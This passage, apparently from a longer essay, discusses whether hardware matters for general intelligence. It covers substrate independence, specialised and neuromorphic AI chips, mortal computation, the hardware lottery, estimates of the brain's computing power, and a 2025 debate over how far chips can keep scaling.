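Substrate independence is the thesis that whether something is a mind depends on how it processes information, not on what it is made of. Much of the philosophical support for this comes from multiple realisability, the idea that physically different systems can have the same mental state. Hilary Putnam argued for it in the 1960s, against the view that pain is a particular physical state of the brain. If that view were right, an octopus could feel pain only if its very different nervous system could be in the same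 physical state as a human brain. Putnam instead proposed functionalism, according to which pain is roughly whatever state results from injury and makes the animal pull away.

Jerry Fodor extended the idea to the sciences in 1974. People have paid for things with coins, strings of shells and cheques, so an economic law about money covers objects with almost nothing physical in common, and nobody could usefully restate it in the terms of physics.

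*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) uses Fodor's idea to argue that larger or better networks won't produce AGI by themselves. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, describes general intelligence at several levels, including computation, evolution, legal norms and economic incentives. He argues that because none of these levels reduces to another, an advance at one isn't in itself an advance at the others. But a change at one level can cause a change at another. The laws of money don't reduce to facts about paper and ink, yet a government that prints enough banknotes will cause inflation. Better training could likewise give a network abilities that only the vocabulary of psychology or law describes well.

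Jaegwon Kim raised one of several philosophical objections to multiple realisability. He compared pain to jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A geologist learns little about one by testing the other. Similarly, if pain in octopuses and pain in people are physically unlike, findings about one may not apply to the other, and "pain" might be a single name for several things. This is a difficulty for a general science of pain, but AGI doesn't require machines and people to think in the same way. For example, a machine could prepare correct tax returns by a method no accountant uses.

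William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that philosophers describe mental states in less detail than brains, which makes the same state seem to have more physical forms than it does. Neuroscientists regularly learn about human brains by studying those of monkeys and rats, so these brains can't differ as much as Putnam's argument for multiple realisability requires. Animals may therefore be weaker evidence for it than he thought. Computers are better evidence, at least for particular abilities, since silicon and brain tissue can both do arithmetic and play chess.

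Putnam later rejected the theory he had founded. He argued that if running a program only means that someone can match a thing's physical states to the program's steps, then a rock runs every program. The usual reply is that a real computer must also be able to respond correctly to inputs it hasn't received. The circuit above produces 2 when given 3 and 4, and it would have produced 0 if given 1 and 4, but we can't say anything similar about the rock.

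The material matters to ability in one respect, speed. A brain made of water pipes might carry out the right steps, but it couldn't catch a ball or finish a conversation within anyone's lifetime. Substrate independence is therefore plausible for abilities only if the material is fast and compact enough for the task.

Whether the material matters to consciousness is a separate question. Someone can believe that silicon could do everything a brain does and still doubt that it would feel anything, roughly the position Searle defended with his Chinese room argument. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, offers another reason for doubt. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts physically affect one another as a whole that can't be divided without losing something, which is measured by a quantity called Φ. If signals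 pass only from input to output, as in the wired neuron, Φ is zero.

Φ depends on the physical wiring, not the program. The theory therefore implies that an emulated brain on an ordinary processor would have almost no consciousness, even if it talked exactly like the original person. Christof Koch, one of the theory's best-known defenders, thinks a chip with brain-like physical feedback might be different.

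The theory is very controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large but simple network of logic gates, which does nothing intelligent, could have a higher Φ than a human brain, and Tononi accepted that such a network would be conscious. Tests of behaviour can't settle the dispute, because an engineer can replace a network that has feedback with a longer one without feedback that gives the same outputs over any chosen limited period. For the same reason, the theory sets no limit on what an ordinary computer can *do*.

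### Chips built around a network

Chip makers now sell or test hardware at many points between the general-purpose processor and the wired neuron. OpenAI designed a chip called Jalapeño for inference with language models, and arranged its memory and connections so that data travel as little as possible. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes tests on models with about 120 billion, 670 billion and a trillion weights. At its peak, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems in the comparison. With the largest model, it could produce 694 tokens a second for one user, against 182. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.)

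OpenAI ran these tests itself and calculated efficiency from the chips' official power ratings, not from the electricity each system drew. Jalapeño remains programmable. Within two months, engineers using an AI model got three models that weren't in the original plan running well on it.

The Canadian start-up Taalas came much closer to the wired neuron. The circuits of its HC1 chip contain the eight billion weights of a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. As Bajic explains in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, ordinary AI hardware keeps its main memory on separate chips, and fetching data from them is thousands of times slower than fetching it from memory on the same chip. HC1's design removes the need for that separate memory. Taalas lists 53 billion transistors on a chip of 815 square millimetres, or fewer than seven per weight.

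Bajic, a co-founder of Taalas, reports a speed of 17,000 tokens a second for one user. He also claims that the system uses a tenth of the power of existing hardware and costs a twentieth as much to build. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* supports the speed claim, since the site got almost 16,000 tokens a second when it tried the Taalas chatbot. The article gives about 230 tokens a second for an Nvidia H200 GPU and 1,936 for Cerebras's specialised chips. An H200 can serve many users at once, however, so the difference in total output is smaller. When the article was written, no outsider had published measurements of the chip's performance, so the claim about power rested on the company's own figures.

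To fit the model on the chip, Taalas stored each weight in three or six bits, and Bajic admits that this made the answers somewhat worse. HC1 can't run any other model, though users can adjust the length of text it considers and add small sets of extra weights. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months. A leading model would need many such chips. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens a second for a model with 671 billion weights.

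AMD (2026) announced in August that it would buy Taalas and combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. It completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional, according to the journalist 박 (2026) in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*.

The model in Taalas's HC1 chip is still software, even though nobody can change the weights inside the chip. The chip contains a permanent copy of the model, much as a printed book contains a permanent copy of a text. Taalas copied the weights from files that Meta had published, and a compressed version of the same model runs, very slowly, on a hobbyist's Raspberry Pi computer.

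### Chips modelled on the brain

A neuromorphic chip has circuits that imitate neurons and synapses, with memory and processing in the same place. Its neurons typically send signals only when there is new information to pass on, so the inactive parts of the chip use little energy. Intel's Loihi 2, released in 2021, is one of the best-known examples.

In 2024 Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico received Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven that contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Intel puts its capacity at 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and its maximum power at 2,600 watts. Sandia's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* describes it as a tool for research on large-scale brain-based computing. Intel does not plan to sell it, according to The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes the Neuromorphic AI Envelope with Hala Point Supercomputer* (2024).

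Intel compares Hala Point's neuron count to that of an owl's brain, as Data Center Dynamics' *Intel unveils 1.15bn neuron neuromorphic system Hala Point* reports. The neuron count is little evidence of ability, because the artificial neurons are much simpler than an owl's and aren't connected like an owl's. At full power, Hala Point also uses about ten thousand times as much power per neuron as a human brain, which has about 75 times as many neurons and runs on roughly 20 watts.

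A test with a language model gives a better idea of what the chips can do. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a model with 370 million weights. Nearly all its weights are −c, 0 or c, where c is a fixed number for each table of weights. The chip can therefore add, subtract or skip an input instead of doing a full multiplication. About 35 per cent of these weights are zero.

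The table gives speed in tokens per second and energy per token in millijoules (mJ), or thousandths of a joule. The transformer is the standard design for language models, and the Jetson is a small Nvidia computer for devices such as robots.

| Machine and model | Writing, 500 tokens | Reading 500 tokens | Reading 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, three-valued model | 41.5/s, 405 mJ | 6,632/s, 3.7 mJ | 6,632/s, 3.7 mJ |
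| Nvidia H100, same model | 13.4/s, 10,100 mJ | 11,400/s, 6.1 mJ | 84,600/s, 0.9 mJ |
| Nvidia H100, transformer of the same size | 22.4/s, 5,500 mJ | 21,600/s, 11.3 mJ | 60,500/s, 3.8 mJ |
| Nvidia Jetson, transformer with 400 million weights | 14.3/s, 723 mJ | 849/s, 11.7 mJ | 1,440/s, 11.5 mJ |

The H100 looks extremely wasteful at generating text in a test that gave it one request at a time, although it is a large data-centre chip designed to handle many at once. Reading a long text uses more of the chip, and it then needs about a quarter as much energy as Loihi 2 for the same model. The Jetson is a fairer comparison for generating text. Loihi 2 was almost three times as fast as the Jetson and used a little over half the energy.

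Abreu and colleagues based the Loihi 2 figures on a preliminary version and expect to improve them. The model is also tiny, with less than a two-thousandth as many weights as the largest one OpenAI ran on Jalapeño. It averaged 39.6 per cent on six multiple-choice tests where guessing would score about 33 per cent. The energy savings may be smaller for a capable model, which would have to be spread over thousands of chips.

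### Mortal computation

All these chips store their weights digitally, so engineers can copy them exactly. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested giving up this ability to save energy.

The neuron with weights 2 and −1 shows how this might work. An analog circuit could represent its inputs as voltages and its weights as settings that control how easily current flows through two components. The current through each component is the voltage multiplied by the setting, and the currents add up where the wires meet. The circuit thus multiplies and adds without any digital arithmetic. (For a negative weight, it needs a second wire whose current it subtracts.)

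Real components vary, though. Suppose the first component on one device lets through 5 per cent more current than its setting indicates. Training on that device would produce a setting of about 1.9 instead of 2, and the neuron would work correctly. If someone copied this setting to a device whose component lets through 5 per cent too little, the effective weight would be about 1.8. Inputs of 3 and 4 would then give an output of 1.4 instead of 2.

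The learned weights suit only the device that learned them, and they are lost when it breaks. Hinton calls this mortal computation, and brains work similarly. As Hooker points out, a person has only one brain for life. Teachers have to explain things because they can't copy their synapses into a pupil's head. One mortal machine could likewise train another on examples of its own answers, but this transfers knowledge much more slowly than copying the weights.

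The usual training method requires exact knowledge of how each weight affects the error, which isn't available for a circuit with unknown flaws. Hinton therefore proposed a different method, but he tested it on small image-recognition tasks using ordinary digital computers. There is no well-known example of a mortal machine running a large language model. Hinton himself has since emphasised that digital models have the advantage because thousands of copies can learn from different data and share the results.

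Mortal computation is an exception to the separation of software and hardware, because its weights won't work unchanged on another machine. Someone who measured the components of the original circuit could still simulate it on an ordinary computer to within the circuit's own electrical noise, but the simulation would use much more energy.

### The hardware lottery

Hardware can also influence which software people think of and develop. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

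Hooker's main example is the neural network. By her account, researchers first invented the standard way of calculating corrections to the weights in 1963, and by 1989 they had combined it with a network design that works well for images. But most of the field took about three decades to accept deep networks, those with many layers, as promising. Ordinary processors handle few instructions at once and exchange data with memory through a narrow channel, so they couldn't train deep networks. Most of the specialised AI computers of the 1980s suited the logic-based programs then in fashion. GPUs, designed for graphics, turned out to suit neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. Hooker writes that a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

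Hooker acknowledges that nobody can know how an idea would have done on other hardware. Chips also can't be the whole explanation in this case, because researchers in the 1980s didn't have the pictures and text now available on the internet. Her more recent example is less certain still. Capsule networks, a design from 2017, were meant to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs, which are best at multiplying matrices. They may not have been a good idea anyway, but the available chips made them hard to test.

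In the Loihi 2 experiment, the three-valued model generated text more slowly than the transformer on an H100, even though it replaces most multiplications with simpler operations. A researcher who had only the H100 and tested only text generation might well have abandoned the model.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the same could happen to alternatives to the transformer, such as text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in stages instead of writing it from left to right. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more optimistic about researchers' influence. It recommends writing algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available, which would also help create a market for those chips.

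Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers prefer to build for models that they expect people to use for years. Development may be getting faster. OpenAI says that AI helped its team take its Jalapeño chip from an initial design to one ready for manufacture in nine months. But OpenAI and Taalas both built their chips to run the kinds of model that already dominate.

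### More ability or a lower price

If AGI is defined by what a system can do, software on ordinary chips could achieve any AGI that these chips could, given enough time and memory, because it could simulate them. Hardware could add a fundamentally new ability only if it used a process that no Turing machine can carry out, such as the one Penrose looks for in the brain.

Cost can still decide whether anyone builds AGI. If a program needed the output of a power station to do one person's job, a chip that ran it on a thousandth of the energy would make it practical. The savings so far are much smaller. Jalapeño does less than twice as much work per watt as its rivals. Loihi 2 has used roughly half the energy of a small GPU, but on a very weak model, and Taalas claims a tenfold saving for a model far behind the leading ones. These results also concern inference, whereas a network gets most of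 its abilities from training. Faster inference can help with training too, because a model that learns by attempting problems can make more attempts in the same time.

New hardware might contribute most by helping researchers discover that a better algorithm works when they would have given up on it if they had only GPUs. Once they knew it worked, they could run it on GPUs too, provided someone could afford to.

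## How much computing power a human-level mind needs

Nobody has a human-level program to measure, so researchers estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to do what the brain does. Their estimates range from about 10¹² FLOP/s, which a good phone can reach, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, which no foreseeable machine could.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compared these estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), after consulting more than thirty experts. He looked for an amount of computing that would be enough, given the right software, rather than the minimum needed. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Enough bricks to do the work of all the steel would suffice, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

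### Counting signals at synapses

A neuron signals by sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along a fibre that branches to thousands of other neurons. At each synapse, where a branch meets another neuron, the spike can release chemicals that push the second neuron's voltage up or down. If the voltage rises far enough, that neuron fires too. In the simplest model, a spike arriving at a synapse adds a fixed amount to the second neuron's voltage, which a computer can imitate with one addition (one FLOP).

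The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, so it has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. It's harder to say how often a spike reaches each one. Neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, and several early estimates used that rate as the average. But spikes use a lot of energy. A 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie suggests that an average of only 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He put the average in the cortex at 0.16. Recordings often show higher rates, perhaps because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike a second, and allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike at each synapse:

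low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

high: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The 100 FLOP allowance covers complications that the simple model leaves out. For example, a spike's effect on the next neuron rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and one engineer budgets 40 FLOP to reproduce this. Synapses also become stronger or weaker with experience, which is a large part of how the brain learns.

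The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for this, which again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He admits that he didn't analyse the two parts separately, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. He adds nothing for other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that drift between cells, or for the activity of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Most of these processes are slower or less precise than spikes, and by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. But his main reason for leaving them out is that most neuroscientists treat them as secondary, and that view could be wrong.

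The science is unsettled, so Carlsmith's figures are careful guesses. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He also makes a narrower estimate of the minimum needed to run a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the role it has in the brain. He gives a 15 per cent chance that this minimum is below 10¹³ FLOP/s, 30 per cent that it is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵, 30 per cent that it is between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷, 20 per cent that it is between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹, and 5 per cent that it is higher.

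### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of what to count. The calculation above counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A program could instead update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike had arrived. Even at one FLOP per update, this would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The estimated computation per synapse rises by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 without any new evidence about the brain.

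The level of detail matters even more. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 what it would take to emulate a brain at different levels, and Carlsmith reports these figures:

| What the computer models | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| A network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| The chemistry of cells (the metabolome) | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
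| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most people seemed to expect that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome, which would require 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. They were not a random sample of scientists, and they were thinking about copying a brain. An AI only has to match a brain's abilities, so it may be able to leave out details that an emulation of a particular person would need.

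Hans Moravec avoided the question of detail by starting from what a piece of the brain does. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and assumed that its job is to detect edges and movement. About a million fibres carry its results to the brain. If each fibre reports ten detections a second, and a computer needs 100 calculations for each, then the retina's work takes

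10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ calculations per second.

Moravec scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. The scaling is uncertain because the brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use. The estimate could therefore be anywhere from 10¹² to 10¹⁵.

The retina also does more than Moravec assumed. For instance, it anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict its output in more detail, and Carlsmith estimates that networks of this kind would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover a whole retina. This is at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure, and would imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. But nobody has shown that the networks have to be so large, so these estimates may be far too high. Estimates for the retina differ this much even though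 we know more about it than about most of the brain.

### Dettmers's estimate and the physical limit

In 2015 the AI researcher Tim Dettmers estimated about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure, and called it an underestimate. He based the figure on dendrites, the branching parts of a neuron that receive signals. Dendrites can do some processing of their own, so a neuron may do more than add up its inputs. He thought such a high figure made a technological singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, unlikely this century.

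That is a good reason to raise the estimate, but Dettmers raised it much too far. He in effect paired every synapse on a neuron with every one of its dendritic branches, although most synapses aren't on any given branch. A program could instead add up the signals on each branch and then combine the results, so the number of operations would depend on the sum of synapses and branches, not their product. He also multiplied by 25 to account for the recent past, pairing each of the last five moments at a synapse with each of the last five in a branch. A program could instead keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it. It could also skip the many synapses that haven't received a spike recently. Together, these changes reduce his figure by a factor of roughly 50,000, to about 2 × 10¹⁶. That is within Carlsmith's range, though it is not a reliable estimate either.

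Some newer evidence supports a figure as high as Dettmers's. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and the network they needed would use about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives the result little weight because the network had to predict the neuron's voltage and individual spikes very precisely, which thinking may not require, and because a smaller network might do as well.

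Physics also provides a rough upper limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts would allow at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. An ordinary operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and leaves one, so it erases at least 8 bits. A perfect computer with the brain's power supply could therefore perform about 10²¹ such operations a second.

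If the brain did the equivalent of 10²¹ FLOP/s, it would be close to the physical limit on energy efficiency for that kind of operation. It probably isn't that efficient, because a single spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The limit isn't strict, though, because a computation can in theory avoid erasing information, and the brain may do something useful that uses very little energy but takes a computer many FLOP to imitate.

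Even a requirement of 10²¹ FLOP/s would not put AGI permanently out of reach, because a million chips running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would together provide that much in theory. Dettmers also argued that large machines lose much of their capacity to moving data, and he wrote about the limits of hardware again in a 2025 essay.

### More memory than arithmetic

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s matches the arithmetic in Carlsmith's central estimate, but it can't hold all the data. Suppose a computer stores the strength of each synapse in one byte, or 8 bits. This is probably generous, since most estimates of the information in a synapse are lower. The lowest count of 10¹⁴ synapses then takes up 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes. A typical data-centre chip of the early 2020s had 80 gigabytes of memory, so the number of chips needed is

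100,000 ÷ 80 = 1,250.

Nvidia's B300, a data-centre chip in use in 2026, has 288 gigabytes of memory. Storing the synapses would take about 350 of these chips, or 3,500 if there are 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith made the same comparison for the V100, a 2017 chip with about 30 gigabytes, and estimated that it would take between 3,000 and 30,000.

At a little over 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, the 350 chips could do several hundred times the arithmetic that one brain needs at Carlsmith's central figure. That would be enough to run several hundred copies of an artificial mind, which could all share one set of synapse strengths, much as many users of a language model already share one set of weights. The first copy would be expensive because of the memory it needs, but the cost per copy could fall to about one chip. Sharing would work less well if every copy kept learning as people do, because each would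 then need memory for its own changes.

All of this assumes that an AI needs a stored number, called a weight, for every synapse. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak calls a popular comparison between the brain and a network with 100 trillion weights "rather hand-wavy". He sees no reason to expect a weight to contribute as much ability as a synapse. Networks seem to make up for weaker reasoning by storing information from huge amounts of data, which takes more weights. They might therefore need more weights than the brain has synapses, or far fewer if someone finds a better way to store that information.

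### The case that a gaming computer would do

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), thinks the requirement is much lower. He gives a 75 per cent chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card on sale in 2023, could run at human speed an AGI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. But he assumes that people have known how to build such a system for about three years and have spent that time making it more efficient, so the first AGI could need a far larger machine.

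Byrnes starts with Carlsmith's method and chooses numbers near the low end: 10¹⁴ synapses, about 0.1 spikes a second, and one FLOP per spike. He then argues that an engineer who understood the brain's method wouldn't have to imitate neurons. Multiplying two numbers directly on a laptop takes vastly less work than simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them. A real example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce it perfectly in software struggled to make his program keep up on a PC a thousand times faster, but less faithful programs had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

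For this reason, Byrnes is willing to reduce the estimate by another factor of perhaps 100, though he says he can't justify the number. He settles on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a cautious upper limit, slightly more than the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s an RTX 4090 can do. The comparison with the calculator is sound within limits, but the size of the saving is a guess, because nobody knows the brain's method well enough to write it down, as people can for multiplication.

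Byrnes also argues that the cortex stores surprisingly little information. He thinks that at least a tenth of it mainly stores the kind of information also found in a language model, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip, and that this would fit into 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10¹¹ bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would reach about the same total, which is only a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes suggests that the brain needs so many synapses because they also perform calculations, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses.

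In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes also conceded that a learning system may need much more capacity than its finished knowledge takes up, because it has to keep track of many possibilities that turn out to be wrong. He still stands by his original conclusion, but a 100-gigabyte mind would exceed the 24 gigabytes on an RTX 4090 and have to keep most of its knowledge in the computer's slower main memory, although it would fit easily on one B300.

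Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI, objects that a system that compresses its memory so heavily would need more computing to use it. Byrnes answers that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, stores a great deal of knowledge compactly, yet by his estimate uses about a tenth as much computing per step as the corresponding part of the cortex uses per thought. But this comparison treats one GPT-3 step as equivalent to a 0.3-second thought, and GPT-3 reasons much less well than people do. Byrnes lists a mistake about memory among the likelier ways he could be wrong, in which case an AGI might need 10 to 100 terabytes of memory.

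### What it takes to learn

These estimates concern a mind that already knows what an adult knows. Learning takes additional computing, and the brain offers a simple way to estimate how much. A billion seconds is about 32 years. A brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for that long has used

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Outside estimates for the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and those for the largest training runs of 2025 are above 10²⁶. If the central estimate is right, developers have therefore already used more than a hundred times as much computing to train one model as a person needs to grow up and master a profession. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a lifetime would take 10²⁶ FLOP, about the same as a large training run. At Dettmers's figure, it would take 10³⁰, far more than anyone has used.

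So unless the brain's computing power is well above Carlsmith's range, insufficient computing power doesn't explain why trained models still lack abilities that people have. Models also learn from far more words than people do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million in thirty years. Ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a realistic amount for training a large model, contain more than twenty thousand times as many words. But people also learn from sight, touch and the results of their own actions, which a word count leaves out.

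Relative to the computing they use for work, people may also need far less computing to learn than AI does. By age 20, a competent engineer's brain has done about 20 times as much computing as it does in a year of work. Byrnes contrasts this with a suggestion by the AI analyst Holden Karnofsky that the ratio for AI might be several hundred million. According to the researcher Carl Shulman, a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but our ancestors would have died of other causes long before that. Byrnes thinks this is only part of the explanation, and that the brain also learns by a different method.

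The brain also has a head start from evolution, which the lifetime calculation leaves out. A newborn's brain already has a layout, ways of learning and a set of drives that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. If a developer had to repeat evolution's search for these features, 10²⁴ FLOP would be nowhere near enough, as Shulman and Bostrom's figures for simulating evolution show. But the human genome has only about three billion letters, which hold less than a gigabyte. That is too little to list the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses, so the genome can contain only instructions for building a brain that learns. Byrnes expects that a small team could work out the important parts of those instructions by trial and error, though nobody has found such instructions yet, and they could be very hard to find even if they are short.

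An AI could need less computing power than the brain, because it need not work as a brain does. Programs with fewer than 50 million weights play chess better than any human, while even a honeybee has about a billion synapses. The human brain may be better suited to science than to chess, but natural selection hardly favoured either, so a machine designed for science might also need much less computing power than a brain. But people may find only an inefficient method, and the first AGI could then need more computing power than the brain, even though a better program would need less. Some forecasters have nevertheless used brain-based estimates to predict dates for AGI, by making further assumptions about how efficiently people will learn to train such programs.

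## Whether chips can supply enough computing power

In December 2025, two researchers who specialise in making AI run efficiently disagreed in public about how much more computing power chips can provide. Tim Dettmers, who once put the brain at 10²¹ FLOP/s, now works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argued that digital computers are close to their physical limits. He gave AI "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling", meaning improvement through more computing power and data. (An AI model wrote over 95 per cent of the essay's text from his dictation, as he disclosed a month later.)

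Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, replied with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. At Together AI, which sells computing power for AI, Fu also leads the work on kernels, the small programs that carry out a GPU's calculations. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he thinks today's AI systems are nowhere near the limits of the chips they run on.

They disagree partly because Dettmers includes physical work in AGI, so a machine that could do every desk job wouldn't qualify. He expects robots to have little impact because data from the physical world are expensive to collect, factories already have specialised machines, and many of the remaining tasks, such as unloading a dishwasher, aren't worth automating. But a robot that isn't worth buying may still be possible to build, and under a definition like Hassabis's, AGI doesn't require robots. Dettmers's argument about chips applies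 to desk work too.

### The cost of moving data

Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to bring them to the same place. Dettmers argues that this movement is now the main burden, because smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but the data still have to travel. Processors keep a little data in a small memory, called a cache, beside the arithmetic circuits, and more in larger caches farther away. All the caches use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because the data travel farther. Dettmers says the burden of moving data grows with the square of the distance. The delay in a plain wire does grow that way, but engineers place amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay grow roughly in proportion to the length.

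Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that a chip can read from its main memory in a second. Suppose that a B300 runs the model with 100 billion weights described earlier, stored at 16 bits each. The weights take up 200 gigabytes, and the chip can read 8,000 gigabytes a second. It has to read every weight to write one token for one user, which takes

200 ÷ 8,000 = 0.025 seconds.

The chip can generate at most 40 tokens a second for this user. The arithmetic for each token takes about 0.00009 seconds, so the chip's arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

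Serving many users at once reduces the waste. With about 280 users, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights. But the chip also stores intermediate results for each conversation and has to read those separately, so long conversations use a lot of bandwidth. Training has less of this problem because the program processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights.

Engineers can also reduce the precision, the number of bits they use for each number. At 4 bits, the same weights take up 50 gigabytes, and the chip could write 160 tokens a second. The arithmetic also gets faster, since multiplying shorter numbers takes smaller circuits. But 4 bits can represent only 16 different values, so the program must round every weight to one of them. To limit the error, it scales the 16 values to fit each small block of weights and stores one extra number per block to record the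 scale.

Dettmers says that a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but that memory couldn't supply data fast enough to keep up. According to *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles*, a guide for programmers, better code can reduce the time a program spends accessing memory, but it mostly can't reduce the arithmetic without changing the calculation. Programmers therefore try to keep the arithmetic circuits busy, which gets harder when arithmetic improves faster than memory.

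### Equal improvements at rising cost

Dettmers's second premise is that linear progress needs exponentially growing resources, so each improvement of the same size takes several times the resources of the one before. He thinks this happens in most fields, and gives the example of particle physicists, who have built ever more expensive experiments without finding out what dark matter is.

AI researchers have measured something similar. In 2020, a group at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to

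C^(−0.05),

where C is the amount of computing in training. Ten times as much computing multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a reduction of 11 per cent. The next 11 per cent takes another tenfold increase. According to Dettmers, developers hardly felt this cost while GPUs were improving exponentially, but now they have to pay it in full.

He is right about prediction error, but progress that looks linear by one measure can be much faster by another. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 1 per cent of steps has about an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 0.5 per cent, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and at 0.25 per cent, about 277. If each tenfold increase in computing power halved the rate of mistakes, each increase would add more steps than the last. The extra computing power would still be expensive, but users might think it was worth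 the money.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4.5 supports Dettmers. The company released this very large model in February 2025 and spoke openly about how hard it had been to train. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) recounts that OpenAI announced the model's retirement two months later and shut it down in July, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it "magic". The improvement evidently wasn't worth the price of running such a large model. But this doesn't show that more computing power had stopped helping, because developers can also use it to let a smaller model practise on problems.

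### Whether GPUs stopped improving in 2018

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years, which became known as Moore's law. For decades, until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also used proportionally less power, so manufacturers could make chips faster without making them hotter.

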